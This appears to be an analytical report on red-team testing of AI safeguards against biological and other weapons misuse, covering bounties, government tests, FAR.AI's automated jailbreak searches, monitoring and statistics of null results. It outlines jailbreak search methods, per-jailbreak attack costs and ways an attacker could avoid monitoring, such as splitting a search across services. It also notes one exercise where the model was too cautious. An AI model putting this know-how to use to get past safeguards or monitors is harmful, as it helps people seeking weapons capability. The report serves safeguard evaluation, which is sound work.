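Anthropic kept running bounties as it redesigned its classifiers, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each bounty used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured effort mainly by the number of queries and left out participants who had 5 per cent or less of their queries refused by the classifiers, since they might have joined to use the model for other purposes.

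| System under attack | Queries | Serious weaknesses (more than five of eight questions at half detail) | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Four at half detail |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | One at half detail |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
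| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None, even at half detail |

Testers who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, while the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Against the final design, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. This is the best result in the series, but the evidence that the final design is better than the one before it is weak. If testers had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the previous campaign, they would still have found one or none in 198,000 queries about half the time. The last two campaigns are also hard to compare with the first two because the questions and rewards changed.

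The campaign against the two-stage system without a probe is the most informative because two groups attacked the same defence. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that answered every question in full detail. Anthropic says in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look considerably safer than it was. A large crowd evidently can't substitute for a few very skilled people, and it remains an open question how the final design would have fared against the same experts.

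Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had several kinds of testers attack its safeguards. In its statement on the model's later suspension, the company said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total on these attacks, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was defending the model against a government order at the time, and the statement mainly concerns cyberattacks. It does not include a separate total for biology or a breakdown of the hours by group.

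### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025 and has moved from single events towards permanent testing. Testing began on 29 July for the first bounty, which covered ChatGPT agent, and on 16 September for the second, which covered GPT-5. Both had a top prize of $25,000.

The GPT-5.5 round opened for applications in April 2026 with the same top prize. In July, OpenAI made the scheme an ongoing programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. Accepted applicants still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

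A continuing programme has a clear advantage over a contest that lasts a few weeks, because jailbreakers can return with new ideas and the developer can see whether a model update has reopened an old weakness. The larger prize might attract better testers. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody was winning, but could equally have done so because a newer model made each jailbreak more dangerous. The announcements of September 2025 and July 2026 don't include the results of the earlier rounds.

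As well as running bounties, OpenAI had 16 biosafety specialists attack ChatGPT agent. They sent in 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a second look, including 25 where the model had been too cautious. Only 16 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how often it did each. Testers and the developer can evidently disagree a good deal about what counts as dangerous, and the developer makes the final decision in its own exercise.

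FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame only some of the layers. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. By September 2025, OpenAI's biological safeguards had undergone more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

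### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak still worked on it. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours to find, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

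This is progress, but I would not read much into the exact ratio. It rests on one pair of systems, which the Institute doesn't name, and a different expert or better luck could have changed it considerably. The 10 minutes also partly reflect a developer's failure to block a jailbreak already in circulation. Seven hours is still less than one working day, although the Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

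As of its review of models released by October 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Simple, widely available methods still broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The Institute attributes the difference mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Greater general ability doesn't seem to make models much more resistant. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, it accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

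From May 2025 the Institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, meeting the company about once a week. OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the models without some of their guardrails. OpenAI also switched off individual defences on request so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. The Institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, and others exposed product configuration mistakes that retraining classifiers would not have fixed.

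OpenAI had also disabled account bans for the Institute. Towards the end of this work, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI and the Institute therefore expected that a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. In a small experiment, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This supports the expectation, but testers who attack a system all day are easier to notice than a patient criminal, so the evidence is weaker than the perfect detection rate suggests.

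### Government results in 2026

The UK Institute's 2026 test results mostly concern cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it received, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published no corresponding result for biology.

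The result might have been different in biology, where companies have concentrated their strongest defences. The Institute has often found jailbreaks much easier to obtain in other areas. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 suggests that the Institute's record of breaking every system may have ended, at least for a time, but this is a developer's summary of a government's work, and it too is mainly about cyberattacks.

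The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent alongside the UK Institute, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven universal attacks each found. Anthropic thanks CAISI for attacking versions of its 2026 classifiers but doesn't say what CAISI found. CAISI's best-documented finding is outside biology. In July 2025, its experts discovered two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

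### What each group of testers can see

Hundreds of paid outsiders with different habits will try things that a small team wouldn't think of, and most of them see roughly what an attacker would see. But they aim for what earns the reward, which in Anthropic's first bounty often meant exploiting the grading.

Specialist firms return for one launch after another, which OpenAI values because they already know its rules and safeguards. That familiarity could also lead them to repeat approaches that worked before, and a firm that wants the next contract has some reason to stay on good terms with the client. These are reasons to include some newcomers in each round, though they don't make the firms' findings wrong.

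In-house staff have the most access, and they don't have to negotiate for it. They can read the code, inspect the training data and repeat an attack on every version of a model. But they share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards, and they work for a company that wants to release the product. They are probably best at finding known kinds of weakness quickly, before outsiders, whose time is expensive, begin testing.

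Government testers can combine deep access with national security knowledge that companies lack. They also see systems from several developers, so they can notice when one company is far behind another. Any single developer would have found it very difficult to produce the UK Institute's comparison of expert hours. Still, the agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, and the company supplied the queries that the government teams used for ChatGPT agent. A government that depends on a company's cooperation for access may be reluctant to embarrass it.

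### Results behind confidentiality agreements

Critics can object that much of this evidence comes from companies testing themselves and then deciding what to publish. The nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's first biology bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who thought a successful jailbreak had been graded unfairly could not have shown the evidence to an independent expert without breaking it.

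Some of this secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and may remain dangerous afterwards if it works on other models. The target questions and answers can be sensitive too. OpenAI's safety advisers used a longer internal report on its safeguards when deciding on the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps that report private and publishes a summary without details that might help attackers. It did the same for its later GPT-6 Sol and Luna models.

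But this reason applies only to methods and dangerous content. Anthropic's public demonstration shows that a company can safely disclose how many people took part, how many hours they spent and whether anyone won. The company named the winners, explained why it considered only one jailbreak fully universal, and admitted that its automated grader had refused to grade about 10 per cent of submissions on one question. It estimated that a better grading process would have changed 0.26 per cent of all results, and regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

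Government testing only partly answers the objection. The UK Institute has seen confidential material and has no product to sell, so its finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak carries more weight than a company's assurance. But it doesn't name the companies in its comparisons, and much of what the public knows about its tests of particular models comes from the developers' documents. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests because they lack the questions and the access.

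Readers can examine Anthropic's bounties in some detail, including several failures, but know little about OpenAI's beyond the rules and prizes. They can't tell from OpenAI's announcements whether anyone won the $25,000 in 2025 or how many people tried.

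## Automated searches in outline and what they have found

Software can send the same attempts to several companies' models in the same week and grade all the answers by the same rules, which none of these bounties did. An outside group can run such a search through the services ordinary customers use and publish the results. How much the results show about a determined attacker depends on whether the software adjusts its attempts after failures.

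### Static and adaptive search

In a static search, the tester prepares every attempt before seeing any of the target's responses. An attempt can run over several turns if the later messages are also written in advance. A language model can write the attempts, as long as it doesn't see the responses. In an adaptive search, later attempts depend on how the target responded to earlier ones. Skilled human testers usually work this way, and software can too.

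A static search gives every model the same test, so it suits comparisons, and the tester knows roughly what it will cost. An adaptive search changes with each model, which makes its results harder to compare but closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. Timm and colleagues observe that static attempts tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective there but cost much more. Researchers have used adaptive search to produce universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers. The FAR.AI study excluded such methods.

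The result of an adaptive test also depends on how long the attacker keeps going. In one of OpenAI's tests, simulated attackers probe a model and change their approach during the conversation, and the model's score reflects its worst result. A bigger budget for the attacker makes the test harder because the model has to withstand every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. The test leaves out the outer classifiers, and OpenAI treats the scores as only a rough guide.

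### Why defenders automate

One reason to automate the search is that there are too many possible jailbreaks for people to try. Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and even software can try only a sample of these. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, about what 1,000 such chips could do in a month. That figure measures effort rather than coverage, since a search can use a lot of computing on variations of the same few ideas.

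Automated tests are also easy to repeat whenever a developer retrains a classifier or releases a model, so developers don't have to pay experts to rediscover old weaknesses. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, then attacked the model again with its newest automated attackers. Running the same tests on two models also allows a direct comparison. OpenAI reports that, on its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

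Finally, a successful search produces training examples. A developer can generate many variants of one working jailbreak and train a classifier to recognise them. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from its automated searches to improve the coverage of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. But once a classifier has been trained on an attack, that attack can no longer test how well it detects new ones. Developers therefore need to keep some attacks out of training, because a classifier may score well on attacks it was trained on only by memorising them.

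Automation doesn't replace human testers. A static search can only rearrange the ideas people put into it, and would probably have missed the product configuration mistakes that the UK AI Security Institute found at OpenAI.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public example of a static search. Its main comparison covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Software assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from the building blocks, most of which FAR.AI had adapted from public sources. One experienced red teamer specified another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work.

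Timm and colleagues scored these jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were technically detailed, and two outside specialists rated each of those. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful. To check that the models would normally refuse, the team sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Almost all the later successes were therefore due to the jailbreaks.

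Running every jailbreak on every request for four models would have taken more than two million tests. Timm and colleagues used three rounds instead and dropped the weak candidates early:

| Round | Requests in each domain | Share a jailbreak had to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 50% |
| Second | 24 different ones | 50% |
| Third | All 72 | 75% |

A jailbreak advanced separately for each model and domain, so one that failed everywhere else could still advance for chemistry on Grok. The first round was lenient. If grading were perfect, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75 per cent would pass it about 97 per cent of the time.

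The final counts include every jailbreak that met the 75 per cent bar in at least one domain:

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert guidance (500 tried) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. The share of attempts that proved universal rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent against Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent against Gemini. Both methods did best against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. But only one person designed the expert pool, and someone else might have found different weaknesses.

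Many of the 385 successes against Grok share building blocks, so one repair could stop a large number of them. The difference between hundreds and none is therefore much more informative than the difference between 385 and 231. It also seems to reflect lasting differences between developers, since the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks either.

FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, when its safeguards blocked every direct request in all five domains before the model produced an answer. Anthropic announced the less restrictive biology classifier in August. The new classifier may be just as hard to jailbreak, but the July test can't show whether it is.

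A test that counts only jailbreaks would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index meant to avoid this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. The index includes a test with common jailbreak methods, and more sophisticated attacks are planned for later versions. For now, it is a better guide to how a model balances refusing and answering than to how well it would withstand an expert attacker.

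### How grading errors affect the counts

FAR.AI's automated grader agreed with human labels on 89.0 per cent of the 600 attempts that its red team checked. It marked 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. In the final biology figures, after relabelling, it missed 20 of 60 successes, or 33.3 per cent.

The false passes hardly matter. At a rate of 2.3 per cent, a useless jailbreak would get credit for one or two requests out of 72, nowhere near the 54 it needs. The misses matter more because they raise the real bar, and by different amounts in different domains. If the grading missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would need the following number of real successes to score 54:

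| Domain | Real successes missed | Real successes needed, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 11.4% | 61 |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 67 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 71 |
| Explosives | 26.9% | More than 72 |
| Biological | 33.3% | More than 72 |

The misses can't really be spread evenly across answers, because the study found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grading presumably catches more of the full, explicit answers that a strong jailbreak produces than of the partial ones, so the table exaggerates the problem for the strongest jailbreaks. The table is still a good reason to treat the counts as minimums and to be wary of comparing domains.

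Grading errors could also eliminate a jailbreak before the final round. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80 per cent of biology requests. With perfect grading, it would pass the first round about 99 per cent of the time. If the grading misses a third of its successes, it appears to work on only 53 per cent of requests, and its chance of passing falls to about 71 per cent.

Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the ranking of the models, because the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7 and 23.0 per cent. This is convincing for Google and xAI, but there is no miss rate for Anthropic or OpenAI. The labellers read 100 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 on GPT-5.5, and after the second look they found no real successes that the grading could have missed. This suggests, reassuringly, that the attacks rarely worked on those two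 models, though both are earlier than the ones in the main comparison.

### The results for biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The 63 universal jailbreaks it found for Grok 4.5 and the 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro were all for other domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is misleading on this point. It describes a cheap attack on Grok that obtained harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the detailed results include no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

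Automated search with expert guidance found 10 biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains, so xAI seems to have repaired its biological safeguards without making the model more robust in general.

Part of the explanation may be an extra layer of defence that the companies apply mainly to biology. When FAR.AI sent direct requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked most of the biological ones before the model had written anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 97 per cent of the technical biological requests and all of the other biological ones, but less than 3 per cent of requests in every other domain. Grok 4.5 blocked a little over 80 per cent in biology, about 39 per cent in chemistry and less than 9 per cent elsewhere. Because these requests contained no jailbreak, the rates don't measure how well the defences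 resist one. The poor grading in biology could also have hidden some successful jailbreaks.

A model that readily helps with explosives may still be hard to jailbreak into helping with pathogens, so the argument that attackers will turn to the least protected model is weaker for biology than FAR.AI's headline comparison suggests.

Newer comparisons cover more models but, like Cisco's success rates, they measure how often safeguards fail and don't show whether any one attack is universal. Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 54 models on resistance to jailbreaks for biological weapons. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt had a 2.9 per cent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 per cent chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance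 of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 45 per cent against Astra and 72 per cent against Neon.

### What a $58 jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also expressed its results in dollars. The simpler of its two measures divides the amount spent on a random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. The average was about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, Grok's average was $24.

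An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and can't buy a sixty-third of a search. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who tries candidates one at a time, tests each on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly:

price of one request × candidates tried × requests per candidate

The model also adjusts for near-duplicates, because variations on one idea are less useful to an attacker than different ideas. On this measure, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 costs $206, more than eight times the simple average. Outside biology, the estimates run from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

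Reasonable changes in method can thus change the price severalfold. All of FAR.AI's variations ranked the models in the same order, with Grok cheapest, Gemini next, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far above both. The dollar figures are best read as a ranking that also shows roughly how far apart the models are.

These cost figures count only what the developer charges for the requests and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they aren't market prices. Someone starting from nothing would also have to build the software, write the target questions and find a way to judge the answers. The measure also depends on each company's prices, so if two models were equally easy to break, the one with the lower price per request would look less secure.

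Where random search found nothing, the study gives a statistical minimum of about $14,200 instead of a price. All four models have this minimum in biology, so the dollar measure can't rank them in that area.

### Searching while someone watches

These prices don't include the risk that a developer will notice the search. An automated search is easy to notice because it has to send many harmful requests to the developer's own service. The first round of FAR.AI's random search tried each of 1,000 jailbreaks on 40 requests, for a total of 40,000 requests to each model.

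Suppose that monitoring had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing each harmful request. It would almost certainly notice a search of 40,000 requests. An attacker who succeeded after 16 candidates, roughly the average for random search against Grok 4.5, would send only 640 requests in that round and have about a 53 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Monitoring therefore adds most to safeguards that are already strong, because strong safeguards force the attacker to keep searching.

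A classifier has to assess one exchange at a time, and a single mistake can let a harmful answer through. A monitor can miss most of an attacker's attempts and still catch the attacker if it connects the ones it detects. OpenAI has automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal.

A developer can respond to such a pattern without banning the account. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. That would hamper an adaptive search in particular, since the attacker would be learning from a stricter model than the one other customers use. A biologist flagged by mistake would face the same restrictions.

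Each company sees only the requests sent to its own service, so someone who splits a search across several services may look less suspicious to each company. Monitoring is also much less likely to catch a person who receives a finished jailbreak from someone else. With the same one-in-1,000 chance of detection per request, a person who asked only the 30 blocked questions in the earlier example would have about a 3 per cent chance of being noticed. If the developer's own searches have found the same jailbreak, the developer can look for it in the traffic. OpenAI said it would keep its automated red teaming running throughout GPT-5.6's deployment.

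## What a search that finds nothing can show

When a search ends without finding a universal jailbreak, a developer can say that testers found none. Readers may take this to mean that nobody could find one with similar effort, or that none exists, but the three claims need very different evidence.

### Three claims that people run together

A complete record of past searches can establish that testers found nothing. The record has to define a universal jailbreak, identify the system under attack, explain the grading and cover every search the developer ran. Suppose a developer runs five independent campaigns, each with a 60 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one campaign finds nothing is 92 per cent, so a developer that published only its best result could nearly always report that testers found nothing.

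The claim that nobody could find a universal jailbreak with a given amount of effort is a prediction about other people. How well a failed search supports it depends on how the testers compare with those people, and on how likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if one existed. The claim is more useful with numbers, for example that a skilled person working alone for 100 hours would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Later searches can then contradict it, which they can't do if it says only that the safeguards are "robust".

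To show that no universal jailbreak exists, a developer would need a proof covering every possible input, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model. The UK AI Security Institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested up to October 2025, which makes the claim less plausible. It is sensible to start by assuming that a universal jailbreak exists and to ask how hard it is to find.

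### A thousand failed draws

A random search gives the cleanest statistics. Suppose a share *p* of the jailbreaks in a pool would work, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on the true share of successes at about three divided by the number of failed draws, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 draws. If the true share were higher, the chance of all 1,000 draws failing would be less than 5 per cent.

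Timm and colleagues drew from a pool of more than 100 million combinations. In a pool of 100 million, a share of 0.3 per cent would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. A tester would have to try 95 million combinations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a working jailbreak if the pool held only one.

The limit is also looser for any one part of the pool. Timm and colleagues spread their 1,000 draws evenly over 23 basic approaches, so each got about 43. Forty-three failures with one approach are compatible with a success rate of nearly 7 per cent, so an attacker who favoured that approach might need only about 15 attempts.

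These figures assume that the test detects every universal jailbreak it samples. If the screening and grading missed half of them, the limit would double to 0.6 per cent, or 600,000 in the pool. This matters most in biology, where the grader missed a third of the individual successes and nobody has measured how often the whole procedure would miss a universal jailbreak.

The $14,200 minimum cost that Timm and colleagues give where they found nothing also comes from the rule of three. They assume that the pool contains as many working jailbreaks as the rule allows, then calculate what an attacker would expect to spend. The result is a lower limit on the average cost, though they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence. If 0.3 per cent of candidates worked, attackers would try about 333 on average, but about 9 per cent of them would succeed within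 the first 33, at roughly a tenth of the average cost.

None of this arithmetic covers jailbreaks outside the pool, such as the adaptive attacks that Timm and colleagues excluded. A new jailbreak from outside the pool could work on the first attempt.

### What an hour of searching is worth

People don't draw jailbreaks at random, so reports of human testing usually give hours instead. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule of three would also apply to time. After 3,000 hours without a success, the upper limit would be one discovery per 1,000 hours, and a person who searched for 40 hours would have at most a 4 per cent chance of finding one. But 500 such people would search for 20,000 hours in total and make about 20 discoveries at that rate. If even one of them posted the method, others could use it without searching.

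The rate isn't constant, however. One of the universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's 2026 classifiers took a tester 100 hours to find. A thousand people who each gave up after ten hours could put in 10,000 hours without finding it.

An invented example shows how much can depend on who does the searching. A developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its system has a universal jailbreak that testers could find. It pays for 1,000 hours of testing, and nobody reports one. If one exists, each newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of finding it in 10 hours, and each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in 100 hours.

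| Programme of 1,000 hours | Chance of missing the jailbreak if it exists | Chance that it exists after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newcomers, 10 hours each | 37% | 27% |
| 10 specialists, 100 hours each | 3% | 3% |
| The same specialists, with graders who overlook half the successes | 20% | 16% |
| The same specialists, who think so alike that they are worth only two | 49% | 33% |

The specialists' null result is much stronger evidence than the newcomers', unless the specialists all try the same things, which makes it slightly weaker than the newcomers'. Incentives can also weaken a null result. If narrow attacks pay best, testers will spend many of the counted hours on those instead of looking for a universal jailbreak.

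A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is stronger evidence for the safeguards if the team had extra advantages than if it tested the normal system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving testers such advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. The testers could have full knowledge of the safeguards, or the developer could loosen the safeguards' thresholds during the test. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

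A developer can learn more by comparing two searches of the same system than by adding up their hours. Suppose a bounty finds 10 weaknesses, an automated search finds 12, and 6 are the same. The bounty found half of what the automated search found, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. That suggests 20 weaknesses in total, 4 of which neither search found. If both searches tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the true number is higher.

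In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal search method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal met in October. A null result from a method with such a record is more convincing than one from a method that has never found a jailbreak.

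### What changes after the test

A null result applies to one version of a system in one setting. Developers retrain classifiers, move thresholds and replace the underlying model, and any of these changes can introduce a weakness that the tested version didn't have. Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology classifier only weeks after FAR.AI had tested the stricter one.

The tested safeguards may also not be running everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). During that time, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models whose biological classifiers were off. The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Even a perfect test of the public product would have missed the gap. The gap doesn't show that any contractor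 misused a model, but anyone who wanted to would have had one less layer of safeguards to defeat.

### From effort to risk

A developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can't do so from the number of hours searched alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for making that decision. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting the evidence or checking it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessment. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. Red-team results, including null results, are part of the evidence in the third step.

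*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Institute's researchers and others, gives a detailed example of the whole argument. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The developer considers only novice attackers with less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

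First, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. This gives *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. The developer then adds this time to the time the project would take with an unguarded model. If a novice can make use of *Q* answers a week, then:

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* weeks without them

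The attacker gets just as far but takes longer. The last step is to estimate how many attackers would keep going that long. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage each success would cause. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the uplift in risk.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each project takes 36 weeks without an assistant or 12 weeks with an unguarded one. A project needs 60 answers that the safeguards block, which adds eight hours of work per answer, or 12 weeks of full-time work in total. Anyone who keeps going long enough to finish has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. These figures are invented, and the example treats finishing as all-or-nothing, which is simpler than the smooth curves that Clymer and colleagues use.

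| Situation | Time needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 36 weeks | 2 | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 weeks | 20 | 0.20 |
| Assistant with working safeguards | 24 weeks | 5 | 0.05 |
| Assistant after a universal jailbreak spreads | Just over 12 weeks | About 20 | About 0.20 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 0.18 disasters a year to 0.03, and a widely shared universal jailbreak raises it back to nearly 0.18.

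In the first step, testers may lack the skill or motivation to find a jailbreak. An employee might not want to delay a launch, and a bored contractor might stop looking. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are better at jailbreaking than most novices, own no shares in the company and earn more when they raise the measured risk. The testers may attempt the requests in any order and submit answers repeatedly, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. When the system would have banned them, they keep their accounts, and the developer instead adds time to their scores based on a separate test of how hard it is to get round its identity checks.

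A null result is hard to use here because it gives the developer no curve to draw. If every tester gave up after 100 hours without a single answer, the developer knows only that *E*(1) was more than 100 hours for those testers. Any longer delay it puts into the model is extrapolation.

The second step, from effort to delay, assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, but spend more time on them. Real attackers might buy a jailbreak, switch to a less guarded model or give up on AI. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the red team use whatever a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks for sale. But an average delay is misleading when it could disappear for all attackers on the same day.

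The third step is the weakest. It depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do, and most of these numbers come from expert judgement. If 15 of the 100 attempts in the example lasted 24 weeks instead of 5, the expected number of disasters with working safeguards would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, even though the red-team results would be the same. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false but a developer can choose cautious values, though too much caution could cause false alarms and unnecessary burdens.

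Despite these weaknesses, the example has an important strength: it doesn't depend on the absence of a universal jailbreak. The developer keeps searching after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing risk rise towards the limit. In one simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, a month was fast enough because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so the risk took three months to cross the limit.

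The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, including the assumption that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic for a widely publicised one. The approach also fails for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, and it doesn't cover well-funded teams. Still, a developer can practise responding within a month and check whether it succeeds, whereas it can never confirm that no jailbreak exists.

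### What companies and laws require before release

Companies ask for much less precise evidence than this in their frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make known biological weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red-teaming, bounties and controlled exemptions for trusted users.

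This is a relative standard. Testers later found universal jailbreaks against classifiers of the same general design, so a system could match the first classifiers and still be vulnerable to one. Anthropic said in its 2025 report on the original protections that it required "significant obstacles" to the most likely routes to harm.

The policy also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry. Developers should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably defeat the safeguards. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, the argument should also cover well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expects to meet the first of these standards continuously but says it can't guarantee this against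 "continually adaptive attackers". It doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

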